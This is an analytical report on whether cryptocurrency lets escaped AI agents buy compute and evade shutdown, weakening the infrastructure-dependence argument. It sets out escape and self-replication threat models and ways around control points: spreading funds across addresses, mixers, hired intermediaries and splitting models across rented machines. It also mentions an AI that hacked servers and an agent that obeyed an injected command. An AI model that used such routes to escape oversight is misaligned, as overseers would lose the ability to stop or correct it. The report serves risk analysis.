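# Whether cryptocurrency weakens the argument that AI systems cannot escape control because they depend on large data centers

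## The argument from infrastructure dependence and the challenge to it

In writing on AI safety, loss of control means that an AI system acts outside anyone's authority and people have no clear way to stop or correct it. The likelihood of this is disputed. According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as described in The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026), current systems are below the level that could enable a loss of control but show early signs of the relevant capabilities. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup. By September, Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, was warning that without more work on safeguards, swarming AI agents could be capable of seizing the internet within six to twelve months.

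A common reply to such warnings is that AI systems depend on hardware that people control. The most capable systems run on expensive computers in very large buildings with well-known owners, who can switch off a system that misbehaves. According to this infrastructure-dependence argument, the need for such hardware limits how much control people can lose. Cryptocurrency complicates the argument because software can now hold money and rent machines without giving a name. How much this matters depends on which step of the argument one challenges.

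### Terms

Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, describe an agent as software that carries out tasks on its own to pursue a goal a human has set. Recent agents do this with a large language model, which interprets instructions, plans steps and uses tools such as a web browser. The model consists of weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run it. At the frontier, running a finished model (inference) takes far less hardware than producing or improving one (training). Most of that hardware consists of GPUs, chips that perform many calculations in parallel.

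An agent can be stored separately from its model's weights, which affects what an escape involves. The essay *Personality Self-Replicators* discusses agents like OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model control a computer. Such an agent is little more than a few text files and calls to a model, so it can reproduce by copying the files. However, it depends on outsiders both to serve the model and to host the files. A system that carries its own weights doesn't need a model provider, but moving those weights is hard for current frontier models, and running them takes powerful hardware.

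Hyperscalers are the few companies that own the largest fleets of data centers. The research institute Epoch AI counts Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as hyperscalers. Customer identification means that a seller checks who a buyer is. Banks call this know-your-customer, or KYC. US rules require financial institutions to do it, and the institutions use the information to stop payments to and from dangerous customers.

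Permissionless money is money that anyone holding a cryptographic key can receive and spend without an institution's approval. Bitcoin is the standard example. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the two fields, lists the ability to create accounts and transfer funds without registration or identification as one of the characteristic features of cryptocurrency. A program can do the same. A wallet is self-custodial if the user, or the program itself, holds the key instead of leaving it with a company.

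### Four premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. An AI outside its operator's control stops unless some hardware runs it.
2. The hardware that dangerous systems need sits mostly in large data centers with identifiable owners.
3. Those owners can find out whom they serve and can cut them off.
4. An agent cannot get round them at a scale that matters.

If all four hold, a dangerous system that slips away from its operator soon loses the machines that make it dangerous.

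Premise 1, that an AI needs hardware, is a fact about computers that both sides accept. Premise 2, the claim about large data centers, depends partly on who owns the chips and, less obviously, on how much hardware a dangerous AI needs. Hyperscalers do own a large share of the world's AI hardware. But if a small model running on a few dozen rented chips could do catastrophic harm, premise 2 would fail however concentrated ownership was and however the agent paid for them.

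The claim that owners can identify and cut off their customers (premise 3) has problems even without cryptocurrency. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the United States could stop an escaped AI by cutting its electricity, and concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law. Two of the five failure modes it identifies are the difficulty of physically locating the agent and the on-site backup power that kept data centers running in two recent events after the grid connection failed. This conclusion concerns governments acting without the owner's cooperation. If private firms do not act voluntarily, the paper says, the realistic option is to go through the courts. An owner who knows that a customer is a rogue agent and wants it gone has a far simpler job, since closing an account takes no court order,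 but it is doubtful whether the owner would know.

The argument depends mostly on the last clause of premise 4. A defender of the argument can admit that a small program might survive for years on a neglected server, as computer viruses do. That possibility doesn't weaken the argument unless this kind of survival leads to something larger.

### Where permissionless money presses

Cryptocurrency challenges the argument's claims about identification and scale. It does not remove an AI system's need for computation, so premise 1 stands. Premise 2 also stands as a description of who owns the chips, because a cryptocurrency wallet does not move them out of hyperscalers' data centers.

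A company that rents out servers ordinarily learns some of what it knows about its customers from their payments. The bank that issued a customer's card checked the cardholder's documents, so an investigator can trace the charge to a person. Payment in cryptocurrency removes this link to a person's identity. Balances belong to addresses derived from cryptographic keys, as Marino and Juels explain, and only a majority of the network's nodes can halt a transfer.

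Sellers can still require identification, however. Marino and Juels find that the surviving points of control are the on- and off-ramps, where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money or for goods and services. A company that sells computing time for tokens is one such point. They add that users can often avoid these controls by choosing exchanges or tokens with lax checks. Permissionless money therefore removes the identification that used to come with payment, but not any that the seller requires. Premise 3 holds only where sellers require it. Allen and colleagues report that current models still fall short of full self-replication and that identity checks are a notable obstacle, which suggests that at least some sellers do require identification.

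The attack on premise 4 needs more machinery, and Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, supply it. A self-sovereign agent, in their definition, sustains its own operation by acquiring and spending resources, without ongoing human participation. It needs a wallet, since it has no legal identity with which to open a bank account. It also needs income. Its expected revenue over a day or a week, E[R], must at least equal its operating cost over the same period:

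E[R] ≥ C_op

where C_op adds up inference, tools, servers, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts.

An agent that clears this bar is still easy to kill, and it is to Qu and colleagues' credit that they are explicit about it. The agent runs on one particular host, or through one account that sits behind an identity check, and whoever shuts that down disables it irrespective of its balance. Their way out is copying. The agent rents further machines, sends its code, keys and memory there, and treats every machine as disposable. The lineage persists as long as new working copies come online faster than others remove them:

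λ_spawn > λ_takedown

The population of copies grows if the agent opens five a week while hosts close four, and eventually shrinks to nothing if the agent opens only three. Opening copies takes money, because each one costs rent. Hosts affect both rates, since they decide whether to admit a new copy and how quickly to expel an old one. Even in the most developed version of the challenge, then, the agent needs both money and a way to get past the hosts.

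Such an agent need not be rogue. The essay *on the loose*, which takes up the same definition, treats self-sovereignty and rogueness as related but distinct, and Qu and colleagues note that someone might release a self-funding agent deliberately, for profit or as an experiment. Whether the agent is rogue matters little to the infrastructure-dependence argument, because once the original operator cannot or will not stop it, only the owners of its hardware are left to do so.

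### The two positions

Haseeb Qureshi, who invests in cryptocurrency companies, made one of the boldest versions of the challenge around 1 September 2026. He wrote that a rogue AI can already get what it needs to replicate from self-custodial wallets and permissionless GPU clouds, which rent out chips without asking customers to identify themselves.

His views six months earlier were more mixed. In Bankless' *Haseeb Quereshi* (2026), a podcast interview from March, he argued that nobody can enforce the law against a self-sovereign agent, because there is no one to jail and the FBI would not know which server rack to look for. But he did not expect such agents to prosper in ordinary trade, because an agent that hires itself out is in effect reselling computing time that its customers could buy directly from the model's developer, so it cannot charge more than cost. He compared self-sovereign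 agents to plankton, surviving on spare resources in odd niches, and thought that their clearest advantage over humans lay in crime. His arguments support the claim that such agents would be hard to stop much more than the claim that they would become large.

*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design for agents that outlive the people they act for, defines "permissionless compute" as computation that anyone, including a program on a blockchain, can buy without an account or the consent of any company or jurisdiction. It claims that an agent can already buy its own inference this way, and calls such an agent unstoppable. *Crypto's final use case*, an earlier Blockworks newsletter on the cryptocurrency industry, imagined AIs paying for decentralized servers and redundant hosting so that nobody could turn them off.

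People with no tokens to promote have said similar things. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from new technologies. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, he described a system that contacts a cloud provider and moves to hardware its developer does not control. After that there is "no one to turn you off", because the system pays for its own service or because the people paying do not know it is there. He mentions Bitcoin as one kind of money it might find. Only the first case depends on cryptocurrency, since a system hidden on someone else's machines does not pay for them.

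These accounts all equate money with resources. Marino and Juels come close to saying so outright when they regard the ability to acquire cryptocurrency as virtually indistinguishable from the ability to acquire resources in general, because it swaps so easily for goods and services. This is plausible for small purchases, since an agent with fifty dollars in a wallet can find somebody who will rent it a server. The opposing view depends on whether it is also true for fifty million dollars' worth of scarce chips.

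That view treats hardware as the limit. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said that taking over the internet on a major scale would require an enormous amount of computing power. That power depends on advanced chips, which are in limited supply and subject to restrictions on distribution and export. Agents "would have to somehow obtain that", he said, and would need human help to expand their access by much. Kevin Hamlen, who directs a cybersecurity institute at the University of Texas at Dallas, applied the same limit to criminals. He judged that the danger will not arrive until they have enough dedicated computing resources for long enough.

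Hamlen's remark matters because criminals have had permissionless money for well over a decade, so if payment had been the only obstacle, they could have removed it long ago. But until recently few criminals had much use for thousands of AI chips, so their failure to acquire them may show a lack of interest more than a lack of access. Neither scientist gave a figure for how much hardware a takeover would need. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports that sceptics have also argued that AI models are too large to move efficiently and would struggle to find enough computing power to operate independently. Anthropic disputes this.

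The two camps are partly answering different questions. Qureshi, Aguirre and Blockworks consider whether anyone could turn off an escaped agent, while Thickstun considers what the agent could accomplish and on what scale. An agent might be impossible to eradicate but have too little hardware to do much, in which case both sides would be right. The infrastructure-dependence argument would then support only the weaker claim that escaped systems stay small, rather than that they die.

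### A simple frame

The disagreement is easier to handle with a formula, which is a deliberate simplification:

attainable compute = min(budget / price, compute whose sellers will deal with the agent)

An AI agent can obtain only as much computing power as it can afford and sellers are willing to sell it. The smaller of these amounts sets the limit, so raising the other has no effect. Cryptocurrency affects both, because it gives the agent money it can spend without anyone's permission and adds willing sellers who accept tokens without asking questions.

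Suppose, using invented round numbers, that a GPU rents for $2 an hour. A month has about 730 hours, so one GPU running continuously costs about $1,460 a month. Suppose also that sellers who will deal with an unidentified customer have 2,000 GPUs in total to rent out.

A small agent that earns $5,840 a month can afford four GPUs, far fewer than the 2,000 available from willing sellers. It would get eight if its income doubled, but still only four if the number of willing sellers doubled. Because money is the limit for this agent, a technology that lets it earn, hold and spend money makes a real difference.

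An agent with $146 million a month could pay for 100,000 GPUs. If willing sellers still offer only 2,000, it can rent only those, for $2.92 million, and the remaining $143.08 million buys no computing power. Doubling the agent's budget would not get it any more GPUs, but doubling the pool of willing sellers would double its hardware. In this example, money limits how many GPUs the agent can rent until its budget reaches $2.92 million a month, and above that the limit is how many GPUs sellers will rent to it.

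The frame treats GPUs as interchangeable, but 2,000 chips scattered among hundreds of owners are a poor substitute for 2,000 in one building with fast links between them, especially for training. It leaves out stolen machines. It also leaves out time, and therefore whether new copies appear faster than existing ones are taken down. Finally, it holds the price fixed, although an agent offering $6 an hour might win over sellers who had refused $2.

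The most serious omission is that money may buy access as well as machines. An agent with a large budget could pay a person, or a company with valid documents, to open accounts for it. Marino and Juels expect cryptocurrency to let agents hire helpers in the physical world, and Thickstun's caveat about human assistance allows for this. If a hired intermediary can get and keep a big account with a hyperscaler, a larger budget raises both terms of the formula, and Thickstun's limit fails in the case where it seemed strongest. If hyperscalers can detect such intermediaries, the surplus $143 million goes unspent.

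## What a cryptocurrency wallet adds to an AI agent

An agent has a budget only if it can hold and spend money. Software has moved money for decades, but ordinarily from an account that a bank opened for a person or company. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) lists the steps required before an agent could transact in its own right in traditional finance, including account opening, identity and anti-money-laundering screening, and a decision about who is liable for the agent. On a blockchain, a program can control an address and transact from it without any of these steps. Gong still assumes that a person or institution takes responsibility for what the agent does, but nobody does so for a rogue agent.

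### How software holds and spends cryptocurrency

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions, and each of the many computers that maintain it (the nodes) keeps a copy. To create a wallet, a program picks a very large random number as the private key. It then computes a public key from the private key, and an address from the public key. This takes a fraction of a second and involves no other party. Anyone can send funds to the address, but moving them out requires the private key.

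To make a payment, the program writes a short message containing the recipient's address and the amount, and signs it. The signature is a number that only someone with the private key could compute, although anyone can check it against the public key. The program then sends the signed message to the network. The nodes check that the signature is valid and that the sender's address holds enough money, and once they agree to add the transaction to the ledger, nobody can erase it. Allen and colleagues describe owning a bitcoin as nothing more than the ledger containing a correctly signed message with the owner's address as the recipient.

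Nobody checks who or what signed a transaction. Marino and Juels point out that developers have already packaged the necessary code for agents in free toolkits, and that a capable agent could write its own from public software libraries. But having an empty wallet means little, because one is so easy to make and somebody still has to send the first funds.

An agent with a "self-custodial" wallet may not have sole control of its money. If the agent runs on a rented server, it keeps its private key there, and whoever controls the machine can ordinarily copy the key and take the funds. The exception is a key kept in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that hides its contents even from the machine's owner.

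Many agents do not hold the private keys to their wallets. Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, offers developers a payment service in which it manages the agent's wallet and the agent's software never handles the key. The developer can cap the size of each payment and the total over a period, and can restrict whom the agent pays. An agent with this kind of wallet spends what its owner allows, like an employee with a company card, so it does not challenge the infrastructure-dependence argument. What follows concerns agents that hold their own keys.

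### How a website charges a program

Card payments suit agents badly because agents often buy very small things. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) cites the payment processor Stripe's standard US online rate of 2.9 percent plus 30 cents. The fee on a one-cent purchase would be about thirty times the price. Cryptocurrency made small payments cheaper years ago, but they did not catch on. Allen and colleagues say this is because people found it tiresome to judge whether each article was worth a few cents. A program can apply a spending rule to thousands of purchases without anyone having to think about them.

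The most widely used standard for such payments is x402, which Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It is named after status code 402, "Payment Required", which the designers of the web reserved for payments but which then went unused. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) gives the example of an agent buying a weather report. The following account of the purchase combines that example with the fuller description in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

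1. The agent requests the report from the weather service's server, as a browser would.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price and an address to pay. The price might be 0.01 USDC, a stablecoin issued by the company Circle.
3. The agent signs an authorization for that amount and repeats the request with the signature attached.
4. The server forwards the signature to a facilitator, a separate service that checks whether it is valid and whether the agent's balance covers the price.
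5. The server prepares the report, and the facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network's fee.
6. The server delivers the report.

According to Coinbase, the payment settles in about a second, and Coinbase's facilitator charges the seller a tenth of a cent per transaction after the first thousand each month. Sellers can also charge by the amount of work done. The buyer authorizes a maximum and the seller takes the actual cost, which suits the sale of inference or computing time.

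x402 is relevant to loss of control because the buyer does not register. According to Cloudflare's developer guide *x402*, clients pay without accounts, sessions or API keys (passwords that link a program's requests to a registered customer). As Ling and colleagues describe it, the signature covers the payee, the amount, a single-use number and an expiry time, but not the payer's name. It also does not cover the item, which they count as a security flaw because a buyer can pay for one item and claim another at the same price.

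The sums so far are tiny. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* puts adjusted x402 volume since launch at roughly $15.0 million over 109.6 million transactions, or about 14 cents each. At the invented price of $2 an hour used above, that money would have kept fewer than a thousand GPUs running for a year. Coinbase gives a higher figure of $28 million for its own facilitator. These totals also don't reliably measure what agents buy. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs, concludes that most x402 volume does not come from agents and that much of it isn't commerce.

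However, low volume is weak evidence about what an agent could do. An agent can also send a seller $50,000 in an ordinary transfer without using x402. The figures do suggest that almost nobody yet buys computing power in bulk through x402.

### Fungible, permissionless and convertible

People who think a wallet solves an agent's hardware problem often conflate three properties when they argue that money is fungible and can therefore buy whatever the agent needs.

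Money is *fungible* if its units are interchangeable, so that a dollar obtained by fraud buys the same things as a dollar earned by selling weather reports. It is *permissionless* if nobody has to approve a transfer. It is *convertible* into a good for a particular buyer if somebody who has the good will accept the money from that buyer.

Whether an agent can use cryptocurrency to get what it needs depends on the seller at least as much as on the money. Suppose an agent has 100 USDC. If a weather service sells queries to anyone for one cent each, the agent can buy 10,000 of them. If a cloud company requires a passport or proof of incorporation before it rents out a server, an agent without those documents can't rent one, even if the company accepts USDC from customers who have them.

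Cryptocurrency weakens the infrastructure-dependence argument only if an AI agent can convert it into dangerous amounts of computing power. Holding cryptocurrency does not give the agent that ability. A currency like bitcoin is permissionless by design and nearly fungible, although an exchange may refuse coins that it can trace to a theft. These two properties give the agent a budget it can spend, but convertibility also depends on how many sellers will deal with it, which they leave open.

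In mid-May 2026, according to Ling and colleagues, one tracking site listed 1,853 servers that charge through the x402 payment standard, and another listed 767 services. Large technology companies have adopted the standard too, and Ling and colleagues mention Google Cloud and Amazon's Bedrock, a service for running AI models. Support for x402 lets a cloud company's customers build agents that pay and websites that charge, but it does not show that Google or Amazon will rent large numbers of chips to a stranger with a funded wallet.

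Marino and Juels argue that convertibility will tend to follow from the technology because of smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that hold funds and release them when a coded condition is met. A supplier who sells through a smart contract knows that the payment will arrive if the goods do, so the two sides don't need to trust each other. Marino and Juels expect this to help agents attract suppliers, including well-intentioned suppliers of computing power who don't know that the buyer is an AI. Some might sell automatically, without checking who the buyer is.

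Guaranteed payment removes only one reason for a seller to check a customer, the fear of not being paid. The seller may still check because the law requires it, or because it wants to avoid attacks being run on its machines and the bad publicity that would follow. The argument is therefore most persuasive for sellers with little to lose, such as the owner of a few spare machines on a token-paid GPU network, and least persuasive for regulated companies with large data centers.

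### Does a wallet make an agent harder to stop?

Marino and Juels think that AI agents with access to cryptocurrency pose a different kind of risk, mainly because of three properties of blockchains. They use *sovereignty* to mean that banks and governments generally cannot freeze an account or halt a transaction, and *immutability* to mean that nobody can reverse a transaction. *Pseudonymity*, the use of addresses instead of names, makes it hard to tell who is behind a payment, or even whether it is a person.

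They conclude from this that developers should treat the mere ability to access cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability, meaning one that suggests a capacity to cause great harm. They also see it as a step towards self-replication, because renting hardware for each copy of an agent costs money. Evaluations of self-replication already test whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet.

These properties can also hurt the agent, as two of Marino and Juels's examples show. Lobstar Wilde, an agent built on OpenClaw, tried to tip someone $100 worth of a token called SOL but accidentally sent tokens worth $450,000. Another agent, AIxbt, sent about $100,000 worth of cryptocurrency to an attacker who had given it a malicious command. A bank might have reversed these payments, but the agents had no one to appeal to. An agent that pays for its own servers could lose them all through one such mistake.

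Allen and colleagues, by contrast, consider it a common misconception that a wallet makes an agent autonomous by letting it earn, spend and "survive" on its own. In their view, this confuses two meanings of autonomy. *Intelligence autonomy* is the ability to act on one's own perception and learning instead of following fixed rules. *Execution autonomy* is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. A wallet provides neither, and whoever operates the servers can still turn them off. It automates payments, so a human doesn't have to approve each one, but they add that conventional payment systems can do this too.

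Ari Juels is an author of both works and co-edited the survey by Allen and colleagues. The two works mostly don't contradict each other, because the survey is about what a wallet does by itself and the earlier paper is about what an agent might do with the money. As Qu and colleagues' account of copying shows, a balance does not protect an agent's only host, but the agent can spend it on copies elsewhere. The money then helps the agent resist shutdown, but only because somebody sells it servers. The survey also considers this possibility in a section on "unstoppable autonomous agents", and treats how to detect and shut them down as an open research problem.

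Marino and Juels state that cryptocurrency is as good as resources in general. If that were true of computing power, an agent with a full wallet could always buy another host, and Allen and colleagues would be wrong to deny that the wallet makes the agent harder to shut down. Any disagreement between the two works is therefore about how readily cryptocurrency can be converted into computing power. The statement is too strong if hosts often refuse, and the survey's own evidence that identity checks still hinder models that try to replicate suggests that it is, at least for now.

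Some of the most worrying cases in Marino and Juels's paper involve harm that can continue after an agent is shut down. In their main scenario, an operator tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Even if someone later finds the agent and shuts it down, the contract stays on the blockchain and can keep taking money from victims. The infrastructure-dependence argument doesn't address this harm, because dependence on data centers limits an AI only while it is running.

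Allen and colleagues explain, however, that running a large model inside a smart contract is impractical because every node repeats every computation in the contract. The agent itself still needs chips somewhere else.

### How permissionless the money is in practice

An agent's bitcoin payments are almost impossible to block, but payments in stablecoins, which most sellers on x402 take, are easier to block.

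An agent that owes rent in dollars has good reason to hold a token pegged to the dollar. Ling and colleagues found that USDC, one such token, made up 98.8 percent of x402's dollar volume on Ethereum-compatible networks in mid-May 2026. Circle, which issues USDC, put the token's share of payments between agents at 99.3 percent in its second-quarter results, according to iProUP's *Agentes de IA hicieron 66,3 millones de pagos con stablecoins*.

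Circle can freeze USDC by adding an address to a deny-list in the token's smart contract. The contract then rejects transfers from that address, even though the holder still has the private key. Allen and colleagues report that both Circle and Tether, which issues the stablecoin USDT, do freeze tokens when sanctions authorities ask them to. The main payment system for agents therefore runs almost entirely on money that a single company can freeze at individual addresses.

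However, the issuer can freeze funds only if it knows which address holds them. An agent can create a thousand addresses and spread its funds among them. It could also keep its savings in bitcoin and buy just enough USDC for the next payment, so that a freeze would cost it a day's spending. Marino and Juels note that stablecoins remain popular with money launderers despite these controls, which suggests that determined users can tolerate them.

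Facilitators are another point of control. Coinbase checks the payer and recipient of every payment against US sanctions lists and for signs of risky transactions, and declines payments that fail. The seller chooses the facilitator, so an agent that Coinbase rejects cannot pay any seller who relies on Coinbase alone. In mid-May, Coinbase handled 32.7 percent of x402 payments, and the three largest facilitators together handled 71 percent. But anyone can set up a facilitator, and Coinbase checks an address's record rather than its owner's identity, so a new address with clean funds would presumably pass.

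Governments have mostly regulated cryptocurrency at its on- and off-ramps, the services such as exchanges that convert it to and from ordinary money. Allen and colleagues trace this to 2013 guidance from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, which applied the rules for money transmitters to exchanges but not to ordinary users. Guidance from 2019 extended the rules to mixers, which pool many users' funds to hide where they came from. An agent that earns tokens and pays its hosts in tokens may never need to convert them to ordinary money through an exchange.

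The companies that host an AI agent probably have to pass an identity check, even if the agent doesn't. A company that rents out servers has to pay for electricity, and few utilities accept USDC. When the company cashes out at an exchange that identifies its customers, the exchange learns who owns the hardware the agent runs on. The infrastructure-dependence argument relies on being able to find that owner.

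Tracing can help for the same reason. Most blockchains are public, so anyone can see the amounts and addresses in every transaction. Investigators usually follow payments to find a criminal, but they could follow a rogue agent's payments to find its hosts. If they knew one of the agent's addresses and saw it send $1,460 every month to an address that an exchange could link to a hosting company, they could ask that company to find the server and shut it down.

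The hard part is learning the agent's address. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of a registry for AI agents, explains that the blockchain does not record the exchange between buyer and website in x402. The payment looks like any other authorized transfer of USDC, a currency with $73.3 billion in circulation, according to iProUP. Payments are even harder to trace when they pass through mixers or use currencies such as Zcash that conceal the parties to a transaction.

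Tracing also takes time. Qu and colleagues describe a race between new copies and takedowns, and investigators who need a month to find each server will lose that race to an agent that opens a new one every week. They have better odds against an agent that rents thousands of chips, because it has to make large, repeated payments and only a limited number of sellers have that much hardware to rent.

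## How much compute weak and strong agents need

The number of GPUs a dangerous agent would need depends on what it does with them. Sixteen GPUs can run one capable model. Running 100,000 agents at once takes roughly 10,000 GPUs, and training a new frontier model takes 100,000 GPUs for months.

In this report, a weak agent runs on a modest number of rented chips, typically using an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. A strong agent is at or near the frontier of AI capability and needs large clusters of chips, either to run many copies of itself or to improve itself.

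### Running one model

A GPU runs a model quickly only if the weights are in its own memory, so an agent first needs enough GPU memory to hold its model's weights. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters, or weights. At one byte (8 bits) each, they take up 671 gigabytes (GB). An Nvidia H100, for several years the standard AI chip, has 80 GB of memory, and suppliers usually rent out H100s in machines of eight. One machine has 640 GB, which is slightly too little, so the operator needs two. Together their sixteen chips have 1,280 GB, which leaves 609 GB for the text the model is working on.

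Running a model takes fewer chips if each chip has more memory. Akamai's *Cloud GPU Pricing* lists a machine with eight 96 GB GPUs at $24 an hour, or about $17,500 a month. R1 fits in the machine's 768 GB with only 97 GB to spare, so the model can't work on much text at once. Akamai requires customers to request access to this machine and keep a valid credit card on file, so an agent with only a cryptocurrency wallet would need somebody else's card.

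An operator can also store the weights less precisely. At 4 bits per parameter, R1 takes up about 336 GB and fits on one machine with eight H100s, though it loses some accuracy.

A larger model does not always need more machines. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. At 8 bits it takes up about 1,000 GB, so it fits on the same sixteen H100s as R1, with 280 GB left over. OpenAI's much smaller gpt-oss-120b fits on one H100.

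### What the chips cost to rent

At $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, sixteen H100s running all month would cost about $23,000 to $35,000. Prices in late 2026 were mostly above that range. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of transactions at neoclouds, companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour in mid-October. It also reports a median advertised price of $3.53 at that time, from 36 listings by 34 providers. Amazon charges more for its Capacity Blocks, which are GPUs reserved in advance for a fixed period. Westenberg's *Is Compute the New Oil?* reports that Amazon raised their price from $5.19 to $5.97 per H100-hour between August and October.

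| Price of an H100, October 2026 | Per GPU-hour | Sixteen GPUs for a month |
|---|---|---|
| Neocloud transactions | $2.74 | $32,000 |
| Median advertised price | $3.53 | $41,200 |
| Amazon Capacity Blocks | $5.97 | $69,700 |

An unidentified agent would probably pay closer to the advertised price than to the transaction price, because it would struggle to negotiate a discount or sign a long contract. The calculations below use $2.74, so they probably underestimate such a buyer's costs.

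Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rents had risen since January 2026 by 35 percent for the H100, 120 percent for the newer B200 and 160 percent for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The figures come from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which took them from the price-tracking company Ornn. If the transaction index rose by the same 35 percent, renting the sixteen H100s cost about $23,700 a month in January.

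The rise then partly reversed. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, drawing on reporting by The Information, says the hourly price of a B200 fell 8.8 percent between 8 and 24 November. One executive at a company that sells inference said multi-year rents for some of the most advanced chips had fallen by 30 to 40 percent within weeks. Most computing power is sold under private long-term contracts, so public prices cover only a small part of the market.

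A doubling or halving of the price matters to an agent that can barely afford the compute it rents, but it matters much less to the comparison between weak and strong agents, whose compute needs differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

An agent can also avoid renting chips by paying a company that runs a model and charges by the token (a word or piece of a word). Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices plunged in 2026 even as GPU rents rose, because of cheaper open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. The higher rents made it more expensive for an agent to run its own copy of a model. An agent that buys tokens still needs a provider willing to serve it, but open weights make it less dependent on any one provider. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* notes that eighteen to twenty-two providers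 were offering each of several popular open models in September 2026, so an agent cut off by one could try the others.

### How many agents one installation serves

Sixteen H100s can run far more than one agent. When producing a token, the chips spend much of the time reading the model's weights from memory. One read can serve many conversations, so operators process conversations in batches. Several agents can share one copy of the model in the same way, each with its own instructions and history.

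Memory limits how large the batch can be. For every conversation, the chips store a cache of intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to process the earlier text again. R1's cache is unusually compact, at about 70 kilobytes (kB) per token. An agent with 32,000 tokens of history, or roughly 24,000 words, needs about 2.25 GB. The 609 GB left over on sixteen H100s would hold about 270 such agents, or somewhat fewer because the software also uses some memory. If each agent had 100,000 tokens of history, about 87 would fit.

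If roughly 150 agents share the sixteen chips, and the chips together write 3,000 tokens a second, each agent gets about 20 tokens a second. That is about fifteen words, several times faster than a person speaks. Each agent's share of the $32,000 monthly rent is about $213. A single agent would have to pay the full $32,000, because the model needs all sixteen chips however few agents use it.

Smaller models cost even less to run. Ornn calculates that an H100 running gpt-oss-120b produces a million tokens of output for $0.27 if it is never idle, and for $0.64 under a more realistic load. At a rental price of $2.74 an hour, $0.64 per million tokens works out to about 1,200 tokens a second. One chip, rented for about $2,000 a month, could therefore run about 60 agents at 20 tokens a second per agent, though on a less capable model than R1.

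The chip need not be new, either. Ornn found that the A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020, ran the same model for $0.29 per million tokens under realistic load, less than half the cost on an H100. Ornn sells data on chip prices, and its comparison combines measurements from different setups, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Still, the comparison suggests that weak agents can run on chips that frontier developers no longer compete for. But in September 2026, customers were already renting 90 percent of the A100 capacity that Ornn tracks, up from 74 percent in March.

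The hardware needed grows in proportion to the number of agents. At 150 agents per sixteen H100s, 100,000 agents need about 10,700 H100s, which cost $21 million a month. A million agents need about 107,000, at $213 million a month. Running that many copies of a weak model therefore takes as much hardware as running a strong agent, even if each copy is no more capable.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing hardware the frontier developers have. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match a given collection of chips in operations per second. The median figures for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta's AI lab and 615,000 for SpaceXAI. The uncertainty is large, with a range of 1 million to 2.5 million for Google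 DeepMind. The million agents above would need about 6 percent of OpenAI's capacity, and the sixteen chips that run one copy of R1 are less than 0.001 percent of it.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that this unit compares chips by their peak rate of low-precision operations. The unit ignores memory and the speed of the links between chips, which often determine whether a model can run at all.

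### Running a much larger model over ordinary links

R1 can run on two adjacent machines. An escaped frontier model might be much larger, and the agent might have to split it across machines from several sellers, connected only by ordinary networks. Developers rarely publish their frontier models' sizes, so any calculation has to start from a guess at the size.

Suppose a model has 10 trillion parameters at 8 bits each, or 10 terabytes (TB) of weights. Twenty machines with eight H100s each have 12.8 TB of memory and would cost about $320,000 a month. The model's layers process each token in sequence, so the agent can put a twentieth of the layers on each machine and have each machine send its results to the next. This arrangement, called pipeline parallelism, needs little communication because the machines exchange only intermediate results.

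1. Between layers, the model represents each token as a list of numbers. If there are 32,768 numbers of one byte each, a machine sends about 32 kB per token.
2. A connection of 1 GB per second could carry about 30,000 tokens a second. Halving this to allow for inefficiency leaves 15,000.
3. Suppose that the model uses only a quarter of its parameters for any one token, as many recent models use only a fraction of theirs. Each parameter in use takes about two operations, so a token takes 5 trillion operations, or 250 billion on each machine.
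4. At 15,000 tokens a second, each machine performs 3.75 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.
5. Eight H100s can perform nearly 16 × 10¹⁵ such operations a second at their peak, so the machines run at a little under 25 percent of capacity.

That is wasteful but workable, since well-run data centers don't reach full capacity either. On these assumptions, ordinary links do not prevent an agent from running a very large model. The model is also small enough to move. Copying 10 TB at 1 GB per second takes less than three hours, although the owner might well notice.

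The agents would run much more slowly if the machines were far apart. A model writes one token at a time, and each token has to pass through all twenty machines before the model can begin the next. The delay between machines is negligible within one data center, but it might be 30 milliseconds between cities a couple of thousand kilometers apart, which adds up to 0.6 seconds over twenty steps. Each agent would then write fewer than two tokens a second.

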